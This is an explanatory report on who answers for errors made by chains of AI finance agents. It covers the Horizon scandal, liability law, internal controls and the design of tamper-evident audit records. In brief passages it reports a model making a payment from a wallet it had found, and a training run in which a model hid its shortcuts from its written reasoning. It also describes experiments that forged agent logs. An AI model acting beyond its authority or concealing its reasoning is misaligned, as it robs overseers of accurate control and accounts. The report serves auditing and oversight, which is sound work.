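Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, run most of Britain's post offices. From 1999 the Post Office moved their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Branch staff entered sales, payments and deliveries of cash, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the staff counted less, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the shortfall, and in many cases prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

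Horizon could show a shortfall when no cash was missing. Because of a fault that came to light in 2015, the screen did not respond properly to the Enter key when a member of staff recorded an £8,000 delivery to a branch. The person pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts showed £32,000 but the branch had £8,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short.

Fujitsu staff could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's Horizon accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and some inserted entries could look as if the branch had made them. Mr Justice Fraser found this in 2019, in a High Court case brought by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, against the Post Office. Support staff needed some access of this kind to repair faults, so it does not imply dishonesty. But the Post Office had denied for years that such changes were possible,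 and had treated the accounts as a record of what the subpostmaster had done.

Fujitsu kept a more detailed audit log, and the Post Office could ask for extracts. When the Court of Appeal reviewed a group of convictions in 2021, it found that in many cases nobody had obtained this data for the original prosecution, so it was of little use to the defendants.

The law of evidence made the defendants' position worse. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, prosecutors relying on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement because it was burdensome even for routine printouts that nobody seriously doubted. The change took effect while the Post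 Office was still installing Horizon.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault. This was very difficult for subpostmasters because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010, but her lawyers did not get all the disclosure they asked for. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

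By then the Post Office had known of a serious problem for years. In July 2013 a barrister advised it that a Fujitsu engineer, who had given expert evidence for the prosecution in several cases, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters did not see this advice until 2020.

According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office settled with 555 claimants in December 2019 for £57.75m, most of which went to legal costs and the case's funders. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest, because individual appeals were taking too long.

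The public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon IT system, led by retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) described the human impact as "disastrous". The Independent reported that Williams had found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves as a result of what happened to them, and that at least 59 had contemplated suicide. Williams concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, and criticised the Post Office and the government for their "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to redress.

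Public money has paid for most of the redress. In its response to the first volume, *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office said that 9,100 people had so far received more than £1.2bn in total. The average is about £130,000, although individual amounts vary widely. Many recipients were never prosecuted but had paid the Post Office to cover shortfalls that may not have existed.

The question of who at the Post Office and Fujitsu was to blame is still partly open. In July, Williams wrote that the inquiry's five remaining volumes were still some months from completion (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). Before publishing, he must warn the people and organisations facing criticism and consider their replies. Warning letters had gone out for the second and third volumes. The police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges, according to Post Office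 Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. The government asked for evidence on the legal presumption that computers work correctly in January 2025, and does not appear to have changed the law since.

The stakes inside a company are usually lower, but an accountable owner can be in a similar position to a subpostmaster. Suppose the head of accounts payable must answer for the €184,000 payment, but the procurement department's developers control the log of what their agent sent and can edit it. The head of accounts payable then cannot prove that the currency was missing when the figure arrived. People may assume that the log is right, as the courts did with Horizon, and conclude that the accounts-payable agent changed kroner to euros by itself.

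### The first losses involving AI agents

Much less is documented about failures by AI agents. In February 2026 a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent away all its holdings of a digital token. The agent could evidently move everything it held on its own, so tracing the error involves no handoff between departments. A firm limit on transfer size would have reduced the loss. Such a limit is useful only if it can block the transaction, whereas Knight's $2m limit was just a number that staff were supposed to remember.

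In June 2026 an OpenAI model made a payment from a wallet it had found, which OpenAI disclosed in October. In the case of the kroner payment, the company had told its agents to pay the supplier, and the error was in the amount. When a model pays from a wallet it has found, the problem is lack of authority, so the payment would be an error even if the amount were correct. A wallet's transaction history can show that money left it, but not whether the owner agreed. As when a checking agent fails, the question of duty falls on the people who gave the model its task and access.

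There appears to be no documented case of a company losing money because one department's AI agent passed an error to another's. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. Few companies seem to run such chains yet, and those that do have little reason to publish their mistakes. The public knows the details of the Citibank, Knight and Horizon failures because of lawsuits, a regulator's investigation and a public inquiry. The press took about ten months to report Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, even though the bank had told its regulators. If a supplier returned an overpayment of €159,300, probably nobody outside the two companies would hear of it.

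## Who answers for the error under law and company rules?

For the supplier that received €184,000 and the bank that sent it, the company made the payment, no matter which of the three agents lost track of the currency. Inside the company, securities law, auditing standards and some industry rules give particular people duties, which can matter even if the company recovers all the money.

### Why an agent's acts bind the company

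An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot pay damages, so US courts must hold a user, developer or other recognised party responsible, as the law firm Gamma Law explains in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

The word "agent" is confusing here because it already has a legal meaning. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can make commitments on the principal's behalf. Software cannot be an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

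The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) takes a similar view. Every US state except New York has adopted this model law. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without review by an individual, and its official comments call such a program a tool of the person using it. Two companies' electronic agents can form a contract without anyone at either company knowing, because the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters foresaw that programs might learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. The federal E-SIGN Act, which applies in New York, has a similar rule on electronic agents.

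The model law covers only dealings between separate persons, and a company counts as one person. A wrong message between the company's procurement, accounts payable and treasury agents is therefore not a transaction under this law. The error first affects the company's legal position towards outsiders when treasury instructs the bank. If the units were separate subsidiaries, messages between their agents could be transactions.

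In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800. A California statute, AB 316, has ruled out a similar defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or point to another party's fault.

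### Recovering the overpayment

The company could first try to recover the money from its bank. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, governs wire transfers between businesses. A customer must normally pay for a transfer that it authorised and the bank carried out as instructed. The New York State Senate's *Erroneous Payment Orders* (2014) sets out an exception for customers and banks that use a security procedure to detect errors. If the customer followed the procedure and the bank would have detected the error had it done the same, the customer owes only the amount it meant to send. The bank must then try to recover the excess from the recipient.

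Suppose the company and its bank had agreed that the bank would hold any payment to this supplier above €50,000 and ask for the invoice. If the bank released the €184,000 without asking, it might have to absorb the excess. The bank could argue that the company intended to send €184,000, since a manager had approved that amount. Even a customer with a good claim must take ordinary care to discover the error and report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank notifies the customer of the transfer. Otherwise the customer is liable for any loss the delay causes the bank.

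The kroner example includes no such agreement, and the bank did exactly what the treasury agent instructed. The company must therefore pay the bank and seek repayment from the supplier.

Like Revlon's lenders, the supplier must usually return what it received by mistake. In the Citibank appeal, Park cites a precedent that resembles the kroner payment because both errors involve a plausible number in the wrong unit. In *PaineWebber v. Levy*, a man who sold shares was paid for 100 times as many as he had, because a broker had not processed a reverse split, which merges many old shares into fewer new ones. The payer's carelessness does not usually defeat the claim, so the company can recover the money without proving which agent was at fault.

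The supplier can keep the €24,700 it was owed. If the company also had €50,000 of other invoices due, the supplier could probably keep that too, leaving €109,300 to return. If the supplier reasonably relied on the payment, it is protected only to the extent that it relied on it, as Park explains. For example, if it honestly believed the money was an advance and spent €30,000 on materials it could not return or use, it might be able to keep that €30,000 but not the rest. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the company may have to join the supplier's other creditors, unless it can trace the money and persuade a court that the money still belongs to the company.

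A Danish court might apply Danish law, which has its own rules on mistaken payments. But in either country, the company's basic argument would be that the invoice shows what it owed.

The law is less settled for consumers who let AI agents shop for them. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, writes that no rule assigns the loss when an agent stays within its spending limit but misreads its instructions. Wagman suggests, among other things, asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Article 4A already takes a similar approach to business transfers when a bank skips an agreed check.

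### Why a bad bargain is harder to undo

A mistaken payment does not change the underlying contract, but an agent can also agree to a bad contract. In an example from the comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a buyer orders 100 widgets, but its own system changes the order to 1,000. If the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only the seller ignored it, the buyer can cancel the erroneous order. An individual who makes an error while ordering from a company's electronic agent can also sometimes withdraw if the agent offered no chance to correct it. A company whose own agent makes the error does not have this protection and must generally rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

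The law of contractual mistake often depends on what the other side knew, which is hard to determine when both sides are programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void for mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer on the other side had known, since the program could only follow its code. It found no knowledge of a mistake and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. A language model's behaviour is much harder to predict from its developer's intentions, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine if an AI agent accepted an absurd price.

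The acquisition memo could lead to a larger loss than the payment. If the company offers $120m based on the memo and the seller accepts, the company will probably have to pay. The December revenue was accurate, and a buyer who misjudges what a business is worth normally bears the loss, unless the seller misled the buyer or knew about the mistake. So the company could recover most or all of the €159,300 but none of the $45m.

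### Accurate books and adequate controls

US law places duties on listed companies whether or not an outsider complains. Section 13 of the Securities Exchange Act, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Periodical and Other Reports*, requires them to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. They must also maintain internal accounting controls. These controls must give reasonable assurance, among other things, that transactions follow management's authorisation and that the company compares its recorded assets with its actual assets at reasonable intervals.

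"Reasonable" means the level of detail and assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs, so a company can have adequate controls and still make an occasional error. Criminal liability under these provisions requires someone to have knowingly falsified the books, circumvented the controls or failed to implement them. An honest mistake in a handoff doesn't meet that standard, but an employee who knew that the currency check was switched off and let payments continue would be at greater risk of criminal liability.

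Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify, in each annual and quarterly report, that they know of no material misstatement and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. Under another section, wilfully certifying a false report can lead to up to 20 years in prison. The officers don't guarantee that every payment is correct, and a misread invoice would not make their certification a crime.

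Section 404 (U.S. Code, *Management assessment of internal controls*) requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting at the end of each fiscal year. At most larger companies, the outside auditor must also report on them. SEC rules (2003) also require management to evaluate any change during a fiscal quarter that has materially affected these controls or is reasonably likely to do so. Replacing a team of invoice clerks with agents could be such a change.

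Management needs a recognised framework to make this assessment, and most US companies use one from COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting, finance and auditing associations. The framework has five components: the control environment (such as who has authority and who answers for what), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies these components to generative AI, including agents.

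COSO recommends a named owner for each generative AI tool, who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the outcome. It also recommends a process steward for workflows in which agents coordinate several steps, and this steward could become the accountable owner of the whole kroner chain. But COSO's sample entry for an invoice-extraction tool lists the owner as "AP Ops", which is a team rather than a person.

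COSO also advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation. How much evidence they should keep depends on whether they rely on the AI for a control. If a manager approves a posting after seeing only the AI's match, the company is relying on the AI and should record the prompt, configuration and model version. If an employee repeats the match, on every item or on a sample, and documents the review, the company may need less evidence about the AI.

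COSO gives an example of a currency error in which a wrong setting made an AI system flag correct transactions between two parts of a company as exceptions, delaying the monthly close by two days. The failure was inconvenient but fairly safe because the system held up the transactions, whereas the accounts-payable agent in the kroner example let the transaction through.

### When one mistake reveals a reportable weakness

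The €159,300 error could be an isolated mistake or a sign of a serious weakness in the company's controls. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing these controls at US listed companies, a weakness can be severe before it has caused any misstatement. Severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement, and on how large that misstatement could be.

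The most serious category is a material weakness, which creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The next, a significant deficiency, is less severe but, in the standard's words as quoted by Fieldguide, "important enough to merit attention" from those who oversee financial reporting. A control may be badly designed, or it may fail in operation despite a good design. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer gives the example of dual authorisation failing for large payments.

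Suppose the company is listed in the US and earns €100m before tax. Auditors often start with a materiality threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, which here is €5m. The €159,300 error is far below that. But suppose the company receives Danish invoices worth 60m kroner a year, and the procurement agent leaves out the currency on one in five. Without a working check, the books would show 12m kroner of purchases, worth about €1.6m, as €12m. The potential misstatement is about €10.4m, twice the threshold.

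| What the company finds after the €184,000 payment | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| One invoice had an unreadable currency, and a routine comparison with supplier statements caught the error within days | A mistake that the controls detected |
| The company has a currency check, but staff skipped it for this batch | A failure in operation, whose severity depends on how often staff skip it and what else it could miss |
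| The handoff has no currency field, but foreign invoices total only 500,000 kroner a year | A design flaw, probably too small to be a material weakness |
| The agent drops the currency on one in five Danish invoices, out of 60m kroner a year, and no later check catches it | Probably a material weakness |

Another control can reduce the severity, but only if it is precise enough. A monthly review of payments above €1m would not have caught this error or most others like it.

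When a chain of agents crosses departments, a company can easily underrate the chain's weaknesses. Procurement might leave out the currency, accounts payable might guess it, and treasury might never see the invoice, yet each department might consider its own fault minor. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor must consider whether deficiencies that affect the same account add up to a material weakness, even if none of them is one on its own. The departments should do the same before the audit.

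If a material weakness still exists at the end of the year, management cannot conclude that its controls are effective and must disclose the weakness publicly. The auditor reports material weaknesses and significant deficiencies in writing to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee financial reporting. The auditor reports lesser deficiencies to management and tells the committee it has done so.

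The annual assessment describes the controls on a single date, so it also matters when a company fixes a problem. A company that adds a currency check in March may have months to test it and report effective controls in December. If it finds the same problem just before year-end, it may have too little time to show that the repair works.

The error in the memo is much larger, but it may not indicate a weakness in financial reporting. If the company pays $120m for the target and records $120m, its books correctly show the price. Part of the overpayment might appear later as a write-down of goodwill, the amount paid above the value of the assets acquired. Who answers for the decision is then mainly a matter of company law. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully selected experts. An AI agent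 is none of these, so the directors' protection probably depends on which person presented the memo and whether it was reasonable to rely on that person.

### Rules that name a responsible person

Two people at the top of the company sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. Britain's Senior Managers regime, which covers banks, insurers and many other financial firms, goes further by requiring a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

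In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, which failed badly. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier running the project. The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that a senior manager cannot avoid responsibility just by citing a supplier's assurances about a system.

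It is less clear which steps would be reasonable when a firm uses AI agents. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, to publish guidance by the end of the year on what the regime requires of senior managers whose firms use AI. The FCA has generally applied its existing rules to AI rather than writing new ones.

The regime would cover the company in the kroner example only if it were a financial firm. However, under the UK Corporate Governance Code, the boards of most large companies listed in London must declare whether their material controls were effective or explain why they have not made that declaration. This duty applies to financial years that began in 2026 or later and rests with the board as a whole.

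Singapore has separate guidance for financial firms and for companies in general. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, its central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines in 2020 saying that financial institutions should identify the senior managers responsible for core functions. In November 2025 it proposed further guidelines on AI risk, which would cover AI agents and make boards and senior management responsible for oversight. IMDA, the media regulator, has a framework for agents that applies across industries. It advises companies to divide responsibilities among decision-makers, developers and users, and to clarify those of outside suppliers. This framework is the closest fit for the kroner chain, but it is voluntary, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

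### The limited reach of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them record events automatically. Companies that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act defines high risk mainly by a system's purpose rather than the amount of money it handles, so an agent that can send €184,000 to the wrong account is not necessarily high-risk.

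The listed purposes include selecting job applicants and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not paying suppliers, keeping accounts or valuing companies. A finance agent could still be high-risk if the company gave it another task, such as scoring the credit of customers who are private individuals or evaluating the performance of the employees who approve payments.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The AI Act also does not settle who must compensate whom for a wrong payment. For ordinary finance agents, accounting law and the company's own controls are more important reasons to keep records than the Act is.

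### What vendor contracts leave with the company

A company that buys its agents from a vendor keeps its duties to regulators. The SEC (2007) states that management is responsible for controls over financial reporting, and management cannot transfer this responsibility by contract. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted by PYMNTS, similarly says that contracts dividing liability between a business and its vendor "do not bind consumers or regulators". The vendor may also be directly liable to outsiders. A US court has allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened them for employers.

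Whether the company recovers its own loss from the vendor can still depend on their contract. The standard business terms of large model developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have typically made customers responsible for checking the accuracy of outputs, excluded lost profits, and limited most claims to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the company had paid €40,000 in fees, it would be at least €119,300 short even after proving that the model caused the whole loss. These terms often include protection against copyright claims, but that protection doesn't cover payment errors.

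New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Only individuals can claim compensation under these rules, so a company that loses money through a wrong payment must rely on its contract or on other law.

The company may also have trouble proving that the vendor was at fault. In the kroner example, the model might have omitted the currency, a software vendor might have left it out of the product's design, or the company's own developers might have removed the field. COSO warns that customers have limited insight into vendors' data, controls and model updates. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability limit, advance notice of model changes and access to the vendor's logs, which it may need to show that the vendor's software dropped the currency.

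## What should be recorded at each handoff?

To claim money from a vendor or settle a dispute between two departments, the company must be able to show what the procurement agent received and what it passed on. An ordinary software log may contain neither, because developers write logs to find bugs and each developer decides which events to record.

An audit record has to serve someone who was not involved, perhaps years later. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives it four properties that logs usually lack:

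- Every record has the same structure, so an investigator can search the records of all three departments for amounts without a currency.
- The system writes a record for every decision, whether or not a developer thought of asking for one.
- Anyone who checks a record can tell whether someone has altered it.
- An investigator who has only some of the records can still work out limits on what the agents could have done.

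The last property is the hardest to achieve. If procurement's records are lost but treasury's record names the earlier record it followed from, an investigator can tell that something is missing and will not conclude that procurement did nothing. For the same reason, a record should contain "currency not checked" rather than a blank, which could also mean that the software failed to save the result. Tallam's software passed a test of this property on 1,000 simulated workflows, but Tallam leaves a full test with working agents to others.

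Existing records often omit much of what should be recorded at a handoff. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier study that ran old agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events, such as "approval comes before payment". The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained times, so the program flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

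### Approvals and waivers

A record of every technical event can still leave out the human decisions behind those events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes linking technical events to approvals, waivers (permissions to skip a requirement) and attestations (formal statements that something is true). In one of the paper's examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model the customer was using, what its instructions were, who approved its release and whether anyone made emergency changes. At many companies, this information is scattered across developers' tools, configuration files and email threads.

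In the kroner example, a manager might have signed a one-month waiver that let the agents go live before anyone had tested them on foreign invoices. An investigator with only the technical record would learn that the procurement agent dropped the currency. The waiver would also show that a person had accepted this risk, and whether the month had run out before the error. Instead of copying the waiver into every handoff record, the company can record the version number of the agent's instructions and use it to look up the approval and the waiver.

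### The record for one invoice

Shah and Kathrotia propose a single record format for every transfer of information into or out of an agent, including when it delegates work to another agent. The software that runs the model writes the record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The table adapts this format to the handoff from procurement to accounts payable, with invented numbers.

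| Field | Entry for the Danish invoice | Does it help to expose the missing currency? |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction number | 20417, the same at every later step | Only by leading to the other records |
| Sending and receiving agents | Procurement agent, accounts-payable agent | No |
| Accountable owner | A named person for each agent | No |
| Model and prompt version | Model release, prompt version 14, handoff format version 3 | Shows whether other invoices have the same problem |
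| Full input | The invoice PDF, total 184,000 DKK | Yes, next to the output |
| Output | Amount: 184,000 | Yes, next to the input |
| Tool calls | PDF reader returned "184,000 DKK" | Yes, and clears the PDF reader |
| Authority relied on | Purchase order for 184,000 DKK | Yes, next to a payment in euros |
| Checks done | Supplier matched; currency not checked | Yes |
| Time | When the first agent sent the output and the second received it | No |

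Someone who looked only at the output might not notice that the currency is missing, but would see it by comparing the output with the input. The tool calls show that the PDF reader worked properly, so the currency disappeared afterwards. If the cause is a missing field in version 3 of the handoff format, investigators can also use the version number to find the other invoices to check.

The record of the next handoff would show "184,000" arriving at the accounts-payable agent and "€184,000" leaving it, with no tool call to open the invoice. The head of accounts payable could use this record to prove that the currency was already missing when the figure arrived, but it would also prove that the accounts-payable agent guessed the currency.

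A program can make some of these comparisons before the money leaves. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, writing and checking a delegation record typically took about 15 microseconds, because no model was involved. The checks caught 91.7% of the planted faults but missed those in which a summary had reworded a condition and lost its meaning. A program can check that "DKK" appears in both the input and the output, but it would need a model to judge whether "confirm the revenue first" still has the same force after two rewrites.

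### Authority passed from agent to agent

A record that names only the agent that made a payment leaves out the person who gave it permission. Much business software handles permissions with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one program access to another without sharing a password. The first program receives a token, which works like a temporary pass. OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth, identifies the person.

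These standards were designed for human users. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a company that uses OAuth unchanged for its agents must either let an agent reuse a person's token or give it a key with very broad access. If the treasury agent reuses the manager's token, the payment system's history will show that the manager released the €184,000, and nobody could later tell from that history whether the manager or the agent did it.

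*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending both standards so that a person can delegate authority to an agent that has its own identity. The agent presents its own credentials together with the manager's token and receives an "on-behalf-of" token that identifies the two separately. The history can then show that the treasury agent acted on behalf of the manager.

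This works well for one step. But the manager may delegate to a coordinating agent, which then delegates to the treasury agent. According to *AI Identity*, no widely used token format yet carries such a chain in a form the recipient can verify. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) cites two drafts in development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, on agents that act for users and on carrying identities from one system to another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a format for delegation chains, but despite the version number, it is one author's proposal and not an adopted standard. For now, a company should record the chain in its own audit records.

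Tallam adds a rule for working out what the last agent in a chain may do. If K₀ is what the manager may do, K₁ is what the manager allows the coordinating agent to do, and K₂ is what that agent allows the treasury agent to do, then the treasury agent's authority is

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂

after removing any permissions that have expired. The treasury agent may do only what all three sets include, so no agent can pass on more authority than it has.

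Suppose the manager may pay any approved supplier up to €250,000, the coordinating agent may do so only for invoices that match a purchase order, and the treasury agent may pay up to €200,000 under the same restrictions. The wrong payment of €184,000 is within this limit, and the matching agent reported a match. A permission based on the purchase order for 184,000 kroner would have worked better, because it would have limited the treasury agent to about €24,700 for this transaction.

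The record should also show how many times agents have used each approval. Shah and Kathrotia warn that agents can act on a single approval several times when they retry a task or resume after a crash. In accounts payable, an agent could pay the same invoice twice.

### One trail across several departments

Each handoff record should include a transaction number shared by all the agents. Without one, the company might be unable to follow an invoice even if every department kept perfect records of its own agent, because procurement could file it under the supplier's invoice number and treasury under the bank's reference. Whoever operates the orchestration layer should issue the number, make sure every agent passes it on, and keep the record formats and clocks consistent, since all the handoffs go through that layer.

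The operator is accountable for the audit trail, but not for the mistakes it reveals. When a chain runs through several vendors' systems, there may be no single operator, so the company should appoint one before the agents handle any payments. It should also store the records where the operator cannot edit them. Otherwise the departments would have to rely on the operator's account of what happened, much as subpostmasters had to rely on the Post Office's account.

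### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later edits visible. A program computes a digest of each entry, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone changes the entry at all. Each new entry includes the digest of the previous one. If rₙ is the content of entry n and H is the function that computes digests, then the digest of that entry is

dₙ = H(rₙ, dₙ₋₁)

Suppose entry 1 contains the procurement agent's output, "184,000". Entry 2 contains the accounts-payable agent's output, "€184,000", and entry 3 contains the manager's approval. After the error is discovered, a developer in procurement changes entry 1 to "184,000 DKK". The digest of entry 1 no longer matches the digest stored in entry 2, so anyone who recomputes it can see that someone has altered the record.

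The developer could try to hide this by recomputing entries 2 and 3 as well, which would work if the developer controlled the whole log and nobody else had kept a later digest. If the company sent the latest digest to its internal auditors every hour, they could detect a change to any entry recorded before the last digest they received. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) builds on systems that periodically post digests to a blockchain, which serves the same purpose. It also notes that the EU AI Act does not require such cryptographic protection, even for the logs of high-risk systems.

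### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain can only protect records as the software wrote them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's records, then made the agent's software write false ones. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain showed no problem in any of the 28 runs.

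Records can have gaps even when nobody sabotages them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and asked for a new one, without recording the first reply or its rejection. With one of the models, 19 of 28 runs had gaps from this or a similar cause, although each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

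Entries can also disappear when several agents write at once. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) lost 9.66% of records with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. Adding a file lock reduced the loss to zero. A company can look for such losses by checking that every payment on its bank statement has a complete set of handoff records under its transaction number. This check would reveal a missing handoff record, but not a record from which the software had omitted a warning.

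Dai and colleagues recommend keeping a second record that the agent's software cannot change. Theirs included all messages between the software and the model, the programs the agent ran, and the files it changed. For one set of runs, they set the rules for comparing the two records in advance and then found 64 of 66 planted alterations. The comparison raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real gaps in 15 of them. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the rates may differ for finance agents.

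A company can get part of this benefit if procurement records what it sent and accounts payable separately records what it received. A difference between the two would show that something went wrong in between. But if the same orchestration software writes both records, a single fault could affect both.

Two records can also agree on something false. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model. The log of the model's messages contained the false result, and only the test program's separate log exposed it. Similarly, if a PDF reader misread "DKK" as "EUR", both departments would record euros, and the company would need the original PDF to discover the mistake.

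### A model's explanation of itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what led to the answer. Suppose the accounts-payable agent wrote, "This supplier normally bills in euros, so the amount is €184,000." The model might have chosen euros because every example in its instructions was in euros, and not mentioned that. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning could then mistake the cause of the error.

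Google has published evidence that models can leave out important parts of their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common, but the model did not take fewer shortcuts. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

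This was a small run and not part of any production model, according to the passage from Google's safety report in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The result shows that training can change how openly a model describes its behaviour, but not that finance agents usually hide their reasons.

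An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping because it can suggest where to look for the error. But if an agent writes "I checked the invoice", the record of its tool calls is much better evidence of whether it opened the invoice.

### Storage, confidentiality and retention

The records take up little space. Those in Shah and Kathrotia's tests averaged 524 bytes because they contained digests and pointers instead of full documents. A company that processed 10,000 invoices a month with five handoffs each would produce 50,000 records, or about 26 megabytes. The invoices would take up about 2 gigabytes a month if each PDF were 200 kilobytes, but the company should keep those anyway. Audit records for agents that work by looking at a screen need more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for 1,000 transfers take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

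Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because a full record of the invoice includes the supplier's bank details and prices, and a record of the acquisition memo could reveal the target's name before the company announces the deal. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping full text in an encrypted or restricted store and using keyed digests for identifiers in the audit record. An outsider with an ordinary digest of a bank account number could compute the digest of every possible account number until one matched. A keyed digest prevents this because computing it requires a secret key.

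This separation also makes it easier to delete old data. The company can delete the text of an invoice from the restricted store and keep its digest, so the hash chain remains intact. Deleting the entries themselves is harder because, as Tallam explains, the company must either keep enough digests to verify the rest of the chain or accept that nobody can check whether the records from before a certain date are complete.

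How long to keep the records depends on local tax and accounting law, and on how long someone might dispute the payment. An agent's memory can extend this period. If the accounts-payable agent saves a note that the Danish supplier bills in euros, the note could cause wrong payments for years. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the history behind such a note for as long as the agent keeps the note. Otherwise, an investigator could find the note that caused a wrong payment but not the invoice it came from.

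## How can a wrong figure be traced to its source?

A handoff record shows what one agent received and what it passed on. The $120m in the acquisition memo resulted from several handoffs, so an investigator has to connect their records to trace its origin. The connected records form the figure's provenance, which covers its sources, the steps that changed it, and who or what took those steps.

### The PROV standard

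The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published a general format for provenance in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes a graph, meaning a set of items with links between them. It has three kinds of item:

- An entity is a thing, such as a document, a dataset or a single figure.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. Multiplying a monthly figure by twelve is an activity.
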